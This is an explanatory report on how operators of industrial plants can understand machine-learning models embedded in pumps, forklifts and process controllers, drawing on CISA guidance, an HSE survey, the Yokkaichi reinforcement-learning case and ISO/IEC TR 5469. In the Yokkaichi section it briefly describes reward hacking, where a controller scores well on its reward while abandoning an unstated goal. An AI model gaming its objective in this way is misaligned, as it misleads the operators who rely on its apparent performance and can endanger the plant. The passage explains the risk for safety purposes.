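# Operator awareness of AI embedded in industrial equipment and safety-critical machinery

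## What embedded industrial AI is and who handles it

Embedded industrial AI is machine learning supplied as part of a machine, a controller or a piece of industrial software, rather than as a separate AI product. A pump may have a fault detector in its control box, a forklift may have a camera system that brakes for pedestrians, and a chemical plant may run software that recommends reactor temperatures. In each case, a developer has fitted the decision rule to data instead of writing it by hand. The developer collects examples, such as vibration recordings from good and worn bearings, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until its outputs match the examples well enough. The people who work with these systems are operators, which here means those who run or supervise a machine or process, not the company that owns it.

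Most of this equipment counts as operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition includes industrial control systems, but also building management, fire control and door-access systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance for owners of critical infrastructure, adopts this definition. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from six other countries.

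The agencies define AI so broadly that even ladder logic qualifies, although it is a way of programming factory controllers with explicit rules and involves no learning. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the word "AI" on a data sheet alone whether a machine contains a learned model. The agencies narrow their guidance to machine learning, large language models and AI agents, because these raise harder safety and security problems. From here on, "embedded AI" means machine learning only.

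### From fixed rules to models that keep learning

Fixed control logic does exactly what an engineer wrote. A rule might close an inlet valve whenever a tank passes 90 per cent full. The proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which dominates the basic layer of process control according to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), belongs here too. It takes the error $e(t)$, the gap between a measurement and the set point (the target value), and computes a correction:

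$$u(t)=K_p\,e(t)+K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau+K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The correction depends on the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the three constants, which stay fixed until someone retunes them.

Conventional model-based control adds a forecast of the plant's behavior. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller contains a process model $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$, which predicts the plant's next state from its present state $x_k$ and the control action $u_k$. At each step, the controller finds the sequence of actions that minimizes the objective $\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)$ over the next $N$ steps, applies the first action, and repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Control suffers when the model represents the real process poorly, so *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing*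 (2025) stresses checking and refining the model regularly.

Machine learning can enter here, when a developer fits $f$ to plant data instead of writing it from physical equations. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) describes the use of recurrent neural networks, which suit sequences of readings, for this purpose in chemical processes. They gave better closed-loop control (control in which the system measures the process and changes it without waiting for a person) than linear models that were also derived from data. There is therefore no sharp line between conventional model-based control and machine learning. The roadmap also lists scarce data, integration with existing controllers, and the difficulty of analysing a black-box network as obstacles to industrial use. If training ends before delivery, the model stays fixed in use. The same readings then always produce the same output, although nobody may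 be able to state the rule that connects them.

Some models keep learning, so their behaviour changes while the plant runs. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a progression from MPC to models fitted to historical data, then to controllers that adjust their own parameters online, and finally to controllers that learn a control law by trial and error without a physical model. The last step loses the interpretability and assurance that safety-critical systems need, so the paper favours a hybrid. Much of the research on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for good outcomes) likewise keeps the PID controller and adds to it. In one method from the process-engineering survey, an agent trains offline on many simulated processes and can then quickly tune the controller of a real process it was not trained on.

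Keeping the old controllers has practical advantages. In a test reported in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025), MPC performed best, but PID also did well and had only three parameters, which were simple to tune. A reinforcement-learning controller took days to tune. The paper recommends learned controllers only for problems that are hard to model.

Whether a model is fixed or keeps changing matters more to an operator than its mathematics. People learn what a machine does by working with it. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) points out that if the model goes on learning, that experience goes out of date, and users may not notice. A fixed model is easier to get to know, but it can become less accurate through drift, when operating conditions move away from those in the training data. A supplier can also replace it overnight with a software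 update.

### Where the AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly describe industrial networks with the Purdue Model, a stack of levels that runs from sensors at the bottom to office systems at the top. CISA uses it to sort AI applications:

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models or spotting large deviations |
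| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room systems and operator screens for one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management software, stores of historical data | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators |
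| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Workflow improvement, analysis of plant and IT data for threats |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models typically work at the business levels, often on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

The level also affects how much an operator is likely to see. An alert at level 2 or a recommendation at level 3 is useful only if it appears on someone's screen. A model inside a level 1 controller can balance loads for years without appearing on any screen, unless a designer decides to show it. The levels are less distinct in practice because some OT devices now come with AI built in, and some of those need an internet connection to work. A component in a machine on the plant floor may therefore depend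 on a supplier's server outside the plant.

### What a British survey found in use

The CISA table mixes established applications with potential ones. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, asked industry for examples of AI that firms were already trialling or using in *Help shape the future of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and health and safety* (2024). HSE regulates the use of AI at work where that affects health and safety, and its use in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery.

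Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, describe what came back. HSE staff entered cases they knew of into a database. An anonymous survey of seven questions, spread mainly on LinkedIn between August and November 2024, supplied 150 more. From 294 entries the team removed 47 that were duplicates, wish-lists or complaints about AI, which left 247 cases in 14 sectors. (The law firm Burges Salmon, in *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive’s regulated sectors?*, gives the total in HSE's own report as over 250 "current and potential" uses.)

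HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2025) announced four areas of use. Sorting software that agreed with the researchers on about 84 per cent of a test sample put the cases into them as follows:

- Health and safety management, such as drafting risk assessments or analysing accident reports: 25.9 per cent.
- Control of equipment and process plant: 21.0 per cent.
- Occupational monitoring, such as cameras that check for protective equipment or warn when people and vehicles come too close: 16.2 per cent.
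- Maintenance systems, such as failure prediction: 3.6 per cent.

The remaining 82 cases, a third of the total, went into "Other".

Much of this involves separate products, such as a chatbot that a manager uses to draft a risk assessment, rather than embedded AI. The control group, with about 52 cases, comes closest to embedded AI. It includes quarry vehicles and farm equipment that steer by computer vision, warehouse forklifts, process software that sets fill-level limits, and refuse lorries whose bin lifts will not operate while a worker stands in the danger zone. The published classification does not record whether the AI came inside a purchased machine, so nobody can get an exact count from it.

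The shares also cannot show how common AI is, because the database counts cases that somebody chose to report, not workplaces with and without AI, and so provides no denominator for a rate. Firms with AI uses to report had more reason to answer. The survey's prompts (hazard detection, risk prediction, safety training, health monitoring) probably steered answers towards safety management, which makes it hard to accept Chambers and colleagues' suggestion that the small maintenance share reflects firms' investment preferences. Mining and quarrying barely appear, which could mean little AI or few respondents in those industries. The paper describes its results as indicative and not statistically representative.

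Surveys probably also undercount embedded AI, because people can only report AI that they know they have. When asked what technique a computer-vision system used, 23.5 per cent answered "Don't know", and the researchers suggest from this that many buyers do not realise the camera contains a neural network. But the respondents had listed the system in a survey about AI, so they may have known that it was AI without knowing which type. Buyers who did not know they had AI would be missing from the data.

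### From model developer to operator

An invented example, a packaged pump, shows how a buyer could end up in that position. The pump, motor, sensors and control box come on one steel frame, with a fault detector inside. CISA distinguishes the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier, the integrator and the plant owner. The example divides the OT supplier in two, since a pump company may well buy its electronics from another company.

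The model developer trains the detector on vibration, temperature and motor-current readings. It controls which pumps, liquids and faults the training data include, so it knows best what they leave out. A component supplier puts the model into a monitoring module and controls the module's software, default alarm threshold and updates. The machine maker, which sells the finished pump, chooses the module, decides where the sensors go and writes the manual. It also decides whether a high fault score only raises an alarm or stops the motor, and whether anyone relies on that stop to protect people, which has legal consequences in the EU.

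At the plant, an integrator connects the pump to the control room and chooses the wording, colour and priority of the alarm. The integrator might reduce a score of 0.83 with three contributing readings to the line "PUMP 3 FAULT". The employer, or deployer, decides what liquid the pump handles and how many hours it runs, sets the procedures and training, and, if the contract allows, chooses whether to accept updates or switch the detector off. The operator has the most immediate contact with the detector but the least control over it. He or she can acknowledge the alarm, walk over and listen to the pump, call maintenance or shut the pump down, but usually cannot see or change the detector's threshold.

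Suppose the employer switches to a thicker liquid. The vibration pattern changes, and the detector raises alarms on a healthy pump or, worse, stops raising them on a failing one. Only the developer knows that the training data contained only thin liquids, and the employer hasn't told the developer about the switch. The operator sees a run of odd alarms. None of them has made a mistake they could easily recognize. CISA tells owners to define each party's responsibilities over the life of the system and to ask suppliers what AI their products contain, but owners have to suspect that a product might contain AI before they would think to ask.

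### What an operator can know about it

Operator awareness, as the later chapters use the term, has four parts. Presence is knowing that the pump contains a learned component. Function is knowing what the component does, for example that it scores vibration and raises an alarm but does not stop the motor. Limits means knowing the conditions in which it fails, such as thick liquids. Current state is knowing what it is doing now, for instance whether it is running, switched off or working from a broken sensor. This is a working division, not an established one. It is useful because an operator can have one kind of knowledge without another, such as knowing that the pump has "AI" in it but wrongly believing that the AI will shut the pump down.

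Situation awareness is a related, established term with a different meaning. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, defined it as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Endsley's *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making* (1994) includes examples from factories and power plants. At the first level, a factory operator perceives the status of machines, parts and backlogs. At the second, a power-plant operator combines separate readings to work out which component is deviating. At the third, an operator predicts what will happen, such as where the next bottleneck will be. All three levels concern the process, so an operator could have excellent situation awareness of a pumping station's flows, pressures and tank levels without knowing that a learned model produces one of the alarms.

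The two still affect each other. Endsley warned in the same chapter that automation may increase the need for situation awareness, because operators who no longer work actively with the information are less likely to keep track of it. Later work widened the concept to include awareness of the automation itself. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes awareness of an AI system's status and performance as critical to overseeing it, and recommends studying systems that learn separately from those that stay static. Endsley now uses the term "agent" situation awareness for awareness of the AI's current mode, its ability to handle the present situation and how well it is performing. This overlaps with awareness of function, limits and current state. Presence is covered separately, by a requirement that designers label AI systems and their outputs.

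Endsley's 1994 chapter also distinguishes a mental model, the lasting knowledge of how a system works, from a situation model, the picture of its current state. Presence, function and limits belong mostly to the mental model. An employer can teach them in a classroom and again after an update. The current state changes from minute to minute, and an operator can only learn it from a display, colleagues or the machine itself.

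## How AI inside equipment changes what operators do

What an operator needs to know about an embedded model depends on what the model can do to the machine. Some models only warn of a fault. Others recommend a setting, run part of the process, or stop a vehicle before it hits someone. The time an operator has to catch a mistake ranges from days with a worn bearing to less than a second with a moving forklift.

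### Fault predictions and alarms

The detector in the packaged pump scores its sensor readings and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The British cases that Chambers and colleagues collected include detectors that instead check images from lorry inspections and video of fairground rides for failing parts. In each case, the operator may see only a line in an alarm list.

How far to trust that line depends on how often the machines are faulty, which the line does not show. In an invented example, a detector makes 1,000 checks on a group of pumps, and in 10 of those checks the pump has a real fault. The detector catches 90 per cent of the faults and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the checks on healthy pumps.

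| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy pump | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.90\times 0.01}{0.90\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.99}\approx 0.15$$

A salesperson could truthfully tell the plant that the detector finds 90 per cent of faults, even though only about 15 per cent of its alarms indicate a real fault.

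An operator who takes "90 per cent" to mean the chance that an alarm is real will stop the pump every time, making about 50 needless stops for 9 useful ones, and few people would keep that up. If the alarms are independent of one another, there is a 37 per cent chance that the first six are all false, and after six trips to a healthy pump an operator might naturally conclude that the detector is broken. An operator who then ignores every alarm will be correct for about five alarms in six but will miss all ten faults. Respondents to the British survey named this risk, which they called alert fatigue, and CISA warns that alarm errors can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. Both are predictions. A later chapter covers the experiments that measure the effect, along with the wider evidence on reliance.

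An operator who knows that an alarm raises the chance of a fault from 1 per cent to 15 per cent can respond more sensibly. That chance justifies a ten-minute look but perhaps not a shutdown. Investigating all 58 or so alarms would take just under ten hours, or 65 minutes for each fault found, compared with 167 hours to do all 1,000 checks by hand. But if a failed pump could release toxic gas, an immediate shutdown might be right even at 15 per cent.

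The share of alarms that are real varies a good deal with the false-alarm rate and with how common faults are. If the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent instead of 5, almost half the alarms would be real. If it stayed at 5 per cent but there were 100 faults in 1,000 checks, two thirds would be real. A plant with old, worn pumps would therefore get more trustworthy alarms from the same detector than a plant with new ones, so the machine maker cannot print one figure in the manual that holds for both. The employer could work out the figure from maintenance records if someone records what each alarm turned out to be.

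In the example, only one silent check in about 940 hides a fault. That rate holds only while the detector performs as it did in testing, and drift can worsen its performance without any signal. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), India's unchanged adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives some everyday causes. The seasons change, or a technician replaces a sensor with a newer version that has a different bias voltage, so the same vibration produces a different reading. False alarms from such a cause also come in runs from one machine, so ten alarms from the pump with the new sensor may amount to only one piece of evidence.

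### Recommendations

A model that recommends a setting uses past and present process data to suggest a value, such as a reactor temperature of 182°C when the operator has been running the reactor at 185°C. The operator sees the value, perhaps with a predicted saving, and enters it, changes it or ignores it.

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, describes two arrangements. In one, the AI calculates set points from past control data and operators refer to them as they work. In the other, the AI enters the set points into the existing controllers, a task operators used to do themselves. The main difference for operators is whether anyone reads the set points before they take effect. Yokogawa expects the advisory arrangement to remove differences due to operator skill. That would help a novice in routine operation, but every shift would also make the same mistake when the advice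 is wrong.

A model fitted to past data can give bad advice because the data reflect what earlier operators chose to do. If they always lowered the temperature when the raw material was poor, the records show low temperatures together with low yields, and a model with no measurement of material quality may recommend a high temperature even when the material is poor. An operator who remembers why people lowered the temperature would catch this, but a newcomer probably would not. The records also contain little about settings that nobody tried, so almost no data support a recommendation far outside the usual range.

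Operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, spent six months reviewing a learned model's recommendations as a step toward automatic control. The model proposed positions for two valves on a distillation column, and operators typed the proposals they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), the computer system that runs the process. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, the synthetic rubber maker that now owns the plant, described the arrangement in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report that Yokogawa sponsored. Operators had previously adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, so they could compare each proposal with what they would have done. Sakura said the long review lowered the risk and helped them understand and trust the model.

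The companies' accounts do not report how many of the model's proposals the operators rejected, or why. That would have been the best evidence on whether operators were checking the proposals. A very high acceptance rate could mean that the model was excellent, or that operators had come to enter its numbers out of routine. If an operator accepts every proposal, the plant is in effect under automatic control, even though a person still types in the numbers.

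TR 5469 mentions using a separate simulation to show a human supervisor the likely outcome of different decisions, which can help with checking the AI's advice. An operator could try 182°C on the simulator before trying it on the reactor. This helps less if the model giving the advice learned from the same simulator, because an error in the simulator would then affect both the advice and the check.

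Language-model assistants give advice as text. An operator might ask why the level in a tower is falling, and the assistant would write an answer using manuals, procedures and recent alarms. Language models mostly run on business networks, but an assistant inside control software would be closer to the industrial process. Engineers usually build some randomness into these models, as CISA points out, so two shifts that ask the same question about the same tower may get different answers.

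Most of the uses reported in the British survey are further from the machinery, such as assistants that answer health and safety queries and a system based on GPT-4 that drafts safety documents. The firm behind the drafting system reported accuracy of over 90 per cent, had managers review every document and did not use it for high-risk operations. An operator dealing with a falling tower level has much less time and no manager to review the answer. A wrong set point may look odd beside the usual one, but a wrong explanation may be harder to notice because it can be fluent and use the right equipment names. If it sends the operator to the wrong valve, the lost time may matter more than the bad advice.

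### Closed-loop control at Yokkaichi

After six months in which operators typed in the model's proposals, the engineers at Yokkaichi connected the model to the valves. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Its liquid must stay near a target level, because swings in level can spoil the product. The column should also run on as much waste heat as possible, to save steam. Sudden changes in air temperature from rain or snow can disturb both the liquid level and the use of waste heat. Neither PID control nor advanced process control (software that predicts how the process will respond and sends set points to PID controllers) had managed to handle both, so operators had been working the valves by hand.

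Yokogawa and JSR, which owned the plant at the time, began the project in August 2020. They used reinforcement learning, with a numerical reward after each action. The particular algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), came from Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Takamitsu Matsubara of the institute calls the design of the reward the key to the whole method. A much simplified reward for this column might be

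$$r_t=-\alpha\,|L_t-L^*|-\beta\,S_t$$

where $L_t$ is the liquid level, $L^*$ its target and $S_t$ the steam used. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the price of a deviation in level against the price of steam. With $\beta$ too high, the software would learn to save steam by letting the level wander. TR 5469 uses the term reward hacking for solutions that score well but break an assumption the designers left out of the score. An operator who watches such a controller sees smooth, confident valve movements in pursuit of the wrong goal.

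Trial and error on a working column would have been dangerous, so the software learned on a simulator. The engineers then tested the resulting controller on past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and on live data. According to Yokogawa, they checked whether control was stable, the product met its specification and veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions. If the model's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they trained it again.

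The companies also had several other safeguards, so "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", as Sakura put it. Rule-based limits restricted what the model could do. The DCS alarms, the emergency shutdown and fire protection systems, and the interlocks, which block an action unless set conditions hold, all stayed active. The companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, and operators could stop it and return to conventional operation.

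The model controlled the valves continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. All of the product met its specification and nobody took over manually. Yokogawa says the operators' only role during that time was monitoring.

Operators were more anxious while monitoring the AI than that suggests. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a collection of interviews with plant staff, one interviewee recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They called even though they could stop it themselves and their colleagues had been reviewing its proposals for months. Perhaps they doubted their authority to stop it, or their judgement of what they were seeing.

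It was reasonable for the operators to doubt the AI. Staff say it can work both valves at once, which a person cannot, so some of its good moves were bound to look strange. But a faulty sensor or a badly trained model could also produce strange moves, and an operator cannot tell the cause from the valve position alone. Stopping the AI is not always safe either. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know that there is black ice on the road, cannot see why an autonomous car is going so slowly, and takes the wheel. At Yokkaichi the operators left the model running and nothing went wrong, but that could have been a mistake if a sensor had been faulty.

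The model went back into service after a maintenance shutdown and ran for most of the following year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it, and reported 40 per cent less steam use than under manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. In 2026 Sakura said that the system had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems.

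All of this evidence concerns one column and comes from the seller, its customer or coverage that the seller paid for. The companies had more reason to publicise a success than to describe a near miss. Still, four years of routine production is some evidence that the controller works, since a plant would be unlikely to keep one that spoiled its butadiene.

The accounts differ on whether the AI controller changed after the shutdown. According to the 2023 announcement, "the same AI control model" stayed in use, although the plant had been modified. Staff said in interviews that a new version with better stability started in April 2022. These accounts could both be true if the companies regard the new version as the same model. But the new version might react differently to snow, and an operator who had spent five winter weeks learning the controller's reactions would need to be told.

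The operators used to make a decision every quarter of an hour, but now they watch and occasionally decide whether to intervene. The model keeps the level within about 5 per cent of its target, and staff hope to reach 2 per cent, which they expect to reduce the workload further. Yokogawa argues that the change improves safety by removing manual inputs and the errors and stress that come with them, which is plausible for an ordinary day.

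The weak point is the fallback, which works only as long as the plant has people who can still run the column by hand. Staff told Yokogawa that if something goes wrong they can stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. On this column, normal operation meant a person adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, because the DCS had never managed them alone. ENEOS Materials gave the retirement of experienced staff as one reason for its interest in AI, and CISA warns that reliance on AI can cause operators to lose the skill of running equipment by hand. After four years, there may be operators on shift who have rarely worked the valves themselves. Operators may also learn from the AI, as staff say they pick up new know-how from watching it make moves that no person would have tried. But watching does not give them practice at adjusting the valves themselves in difficult conditions, such as a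 snowstorm, with the AI switched off.

### Automatic intervention

The driver of a forklift with person detection stays in charge until an emergency, and on most trips sees no effect from the system. Cameras send images to a model, which marks the people it finds. Software estimates how far away they are and can sound a warning, slow the truck or brake.

The distance a truck needs to stop has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes act and the distance it covers while braking:

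$$d=v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay and $a$ the deceleration. Take a truck at 3 m/s, a brisk jogging pace, that brakes at 3 m/s². Braking takes 1.5 m. A system with a delay of 0.3 s adds 0.9 m, so it needs 2.4 m in all. A driver with a delay of 1 s adds 3 m and needs 4.5 m. Both distances grow quickly with speed or on a slippery floor:

| Conditions | System, 0.3 s delay | Driver, 1 s delay |
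|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² | 2.4 m | 4.5 m |
| 4 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² | 3.9 m | 6.7 m |
| 3 m/s, braking at 1.5 m/s² | 3.9 m | 6.0 m |

The system can therefore prevent collisions that no driver could. By the same numbers, a driver told to "take over if the system fails" cannot act as its back-up, because the driver would have to react before knowing that it had failed. If a pedestrian is standing still in the aisle, the driver has to react when the truck is 4.5 m away to stop it unaided. A driver who expects the truck to brake waits, and 0.7 s later the truck is 2.4 m away, the last point at which the system can stop it. If the system does not brake there and the driver starts to react, the truck reaches the pedestrian 0.8 s later at full speed, before the driver's braking has any effect. Even a driver who starts to react at 3.5 m hits the pedestrian at about 2.4 m/s.

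A missed detection also gives no warning. The software can report a dead camera or a dirty lens, because those faults show in the signal, but when it fails to recognise a person, the truck behaves just as it does in an empty aisle. It may miss someone who is crouching behind a pallet or standing in light unlike that in the training images. In the case database of Chambers and colleagues, a British firm that monitors its site with cameras reported trouble with blind spots and camera placement. Survey respondents worried that vision systems might fail to detect hazards for some demographic groups.

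Drivers therefore learn more from experience about when the truck brakes than about when it fails to. They notice when it brakes for a colleague or for a high-visibility jacket on a hook. They rarely notice when it misses a person, because they have usually seen the person already and are slowing down anyway. A driver can grow confident over months without learning anything about these misses, which are the failures that matter. The experiments on reliance address whether drivers do become complacent.

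A system that only warns the driver needs more room than either of the others. The driver's full second of reaction time comes after the system's own 0.3 s, which brings the total to 5.4 m at 3 m/s. To be useful, the system has to react to people further away, many of whom will never step into the truck's path. It therefore gives more false alarms, and the same arithmetic applies as for the pump detector.

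Some refuse lorries have bin lifts that will not move while a worker stands in the danger zone, which avoids part of this problem. If the worker is already there when the operator presses the button, the lift does not start, so it does not have to stop in time. The operator also learns from the lack of movement that the system has detected something. But if the camera misses the worker, the lift starts as usual, and the operator has no more warning than the forklift driver.

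A change at the site can make an intervention fail even if the camera works as well as before. TR 5469 describes a model that calculates how close an operator can safely get to a machine. If someone speeds up the machine and the model does not account for the change, its results become wrong even though the sensor readings look the same. The forklift would have a similar problem if the employer raised its top speed from 3 to 4 m/s and left the braking point at 2.4 m. The truck would detect the pedestrian and brake at the same point as before, but still hit them at almost 3 m/s.

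### How safety standards classify the AI's role

How people use the forklift camera partly determines whether it is a convenience or a protection on which lives depend. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that covers the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Its basic standard for all industries is IEC 61508. A safety function keeps equipment in a safe state, or brings it to one, when a particular hazard arises. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop and the protective stop as examples.

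TR 5469 offers a way to sort AI by its role in such a function. It presents the scheme as an example, with these usage levels (the machines in the last column are illustrations):

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system, where automatic decisions by the AI are possible | Camera model that triggers a forklift's protective braking |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system, but cannot make automatic decisions | Model that checks the health of a safety sensor |
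| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Offline tool for designing braking logic |
| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Offline tool for designing a diagnostic display |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Process controller that changes how often interlocks have to act |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of strict separation | Energy adviser isolated from the safety system |

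The Yokkaichi controller would probably fall under C. It is not a safety function, but poor control could push the column towards its limits more often and put more demands on the interlocks. A pump detector that only advises maintenance could be C or D. If the plant relies on it to stop the motor before someone gets hurt, it moves up to A1, even though the model is the same.

The forklift camera can change level in the same way. Level C includes AI that clearly adds some protection but whose failure does not make the risk unacceptable. A warehouse that uses barriers to keep pedestrians out of the aisles, with truck cameras as an extra, could argue that the cameras belong in level C. If a manager later removes the barriers because "the trucks have cameras now", the cameras become essential, even though the software has not changed. They also become essential if a driver stops looking down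 the aisle, but no safety file will record that change.

The second part of the scheme classifies the technology by how well engineers can assure it. In Class I, they can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and tests that reduce the risk sufficiently. In Class III, they know of no such methods. A simple linear model with hand-set parameters can be Class I, while deep-learning models more likely belong in Class II or III. TR 5469 offers no adequate set of methods for Class III at any level from A1 to C. It also assumes that AI at those levels learns only during development, so a person detector that kept learning in the warehouse would fall outside the scheme. It allows learning during operation only at level D.

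Designers can also limit the harm a model does when it is wrong. Egawa and Mariani summarise three arrangements from a draft of TR 5469: a simpler back-up without AI, a supervisor function that keeps the AI's actions within safe limits, and several models whose outputs the system compares. Yokkaichi uses rule-based limits backed by conventional protection. Limits work there because engineers can specify dangerous valve positions in advance. They help much less when a model misses a pedestrian, because "nobody there" is also its normal output when the area is clear.

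Person detection therefore tends to need a second means of detection. Suppose each of two detectors misses one person in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. If both were trained on the same images and fail in the same poor light, they may both miss the same person in close to one in 100 cases. For this reason, Egawa and Mariani call for diversity as well as redundancy, with different teams, training data and types of sensor. A driver cannot tell from the cab whether two cameras on the mast have independent errors.

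An earlier ISO report on machine learning in machinery (2021) covers applications that act within specific limits and leaves out safety systems with AI, such as safety-related sensors. TR 5469 fills some of that gap, but *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, objects that its usage levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system and its application. The published table still does not account for severity, so a camera that stops a slow conveyor and one that stops a heavy forklift could both be A1. Engineers are supposed to assess severity separately, under standards such as IEC 61508, which partly answers the objection, but an operator or buyer still cannot judge the danger from the level alone.

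A joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 covers requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and for AI that helps engineers develop safety functions, according to DIN's German project notice, *Artificial intelligence*. These requirements are meant to be used alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will contain guidance for developers, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give example applications. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

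## How information about the AI reaches operators or gets lost

The developer of a forklift's person detector can check a test report to see how often it misses someone who is crouching. The driver depends on what several companies pass on, and each has reasons to shorten it. The best-documented loss of such information involved the Boeing 737 MAX, not an AI system. The invented pump example makes it easier to follow how information is passed along in industry.

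### From the test report to the alarm line

Suppose the developer tests the pump's fault detector on recordings of 1,000 real faults. In 900 of them the pump was running at full speed, and the detector catches 864. In the other 100 the pump was running below half speed, and it catches 36. The overall result is 900 out of 1,000, or 90 per cent. A plant that slows its pumps at night to save power would get 36 per cent on the night shift. This is what might remain of that result at each step:

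| Document | What a reader finds there |
|---|---|
| Developer's test report | 864 of 900 faults caught at full speed, 36 of 100 below half speed |
| Component supplier's data sheet | "Detects 90% of faults" |
| Machine manual | "The control unit monitors the pump for early signs of failure" |
| Site procedure | "On PUMP 3 FAULT, call maintenance" |
| Operator's screen | "PUMP 3 FAULT", or nothing |

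Nobody in this chain has lied. A single percentage fits on a data sheet and is easy to compare with a competitor's. The developer may also want to keep the breakdown secret because it hints at which pumps and faults the training data cover, and those data were probably expensive to collect. Some of the recordings may belong to earlier customers. CISA advises plant owners to restrict what suppliers do with their operating data, so a developer that honours such terms may be unable to say where its training data came from. But these are poor reasons for withholding the detector's low-speed results. Disclosing that it catches about a third of faults below half speed would tell a competitor very little, although it would make the detector harder to sell.

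Sometimes the developer has nothing to pass on because it never tested the detector at low speed. A reader of the data sheet cannot tell an untested condition from one the detector handled well unless the supplier lists the untested conditions.

The machine maker may know only the 90 per cent figure. It probably writes one manual for a whole range of pumps, some with the detector and some without, so it leaves out anything specific to one model or liquid. It may warn that the system might not detect all faults, but that is true of every detector, so the operator doesn't learn when to be careful.

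Integrators can combine products in ways that create behaviour no supplier's document describes. For example, a detector may repeat its alarm every minute while the score stays high, while the control-room software merges repeated alarms into one line. Both manuals are accurate, but an operator who sees the alarm appear only once may reasonably think the fault has cleared. Only the integrator works with both products, and its contract may require only wiring diagrams and an alarm list.

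The employer then writes a procedure that tells operators what to do but not why. Brevity helps in an emergency, but operators need the reasons to interpret an unusual alarm. CISA recommends written procedures for AI-related operations and incidents. It also recommends that staff learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. To do that, they have to know which alarms come from an AI model, and on many screens those alarms could look the same as one from a float switch. CISA recommends logging the AI's actions under a separate identity for audits and investigations. Screens could also show that identity next to the AI's alarms.

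### Updates after the training is over

An operator who has learned all of this correctly can still be wrong after the next software update. In the previous chapter's example, the detector made 1,000 checks, 10 of them on faulty pumps. Suppose customers complain about false alarms and the supplier raises the threshold:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, out of 10 | 9 | 7 |
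| False alarms | 49.5 | 9.9 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 15% | 41% |
| Silent checks that hide a fault | 1 in about 940 | 1 in about 330 |

The release note might read "fewer nuisance alarms", which is accurate. But an operator trained on the old version will now take alarms too lightly and trust the absence of an alarm too much. The operator will learn to take alarms more seriously within a few months, as more of them turn out to be real, but will be very slow to learn that the system can miss faults as often as it does, because missed faults are rare.

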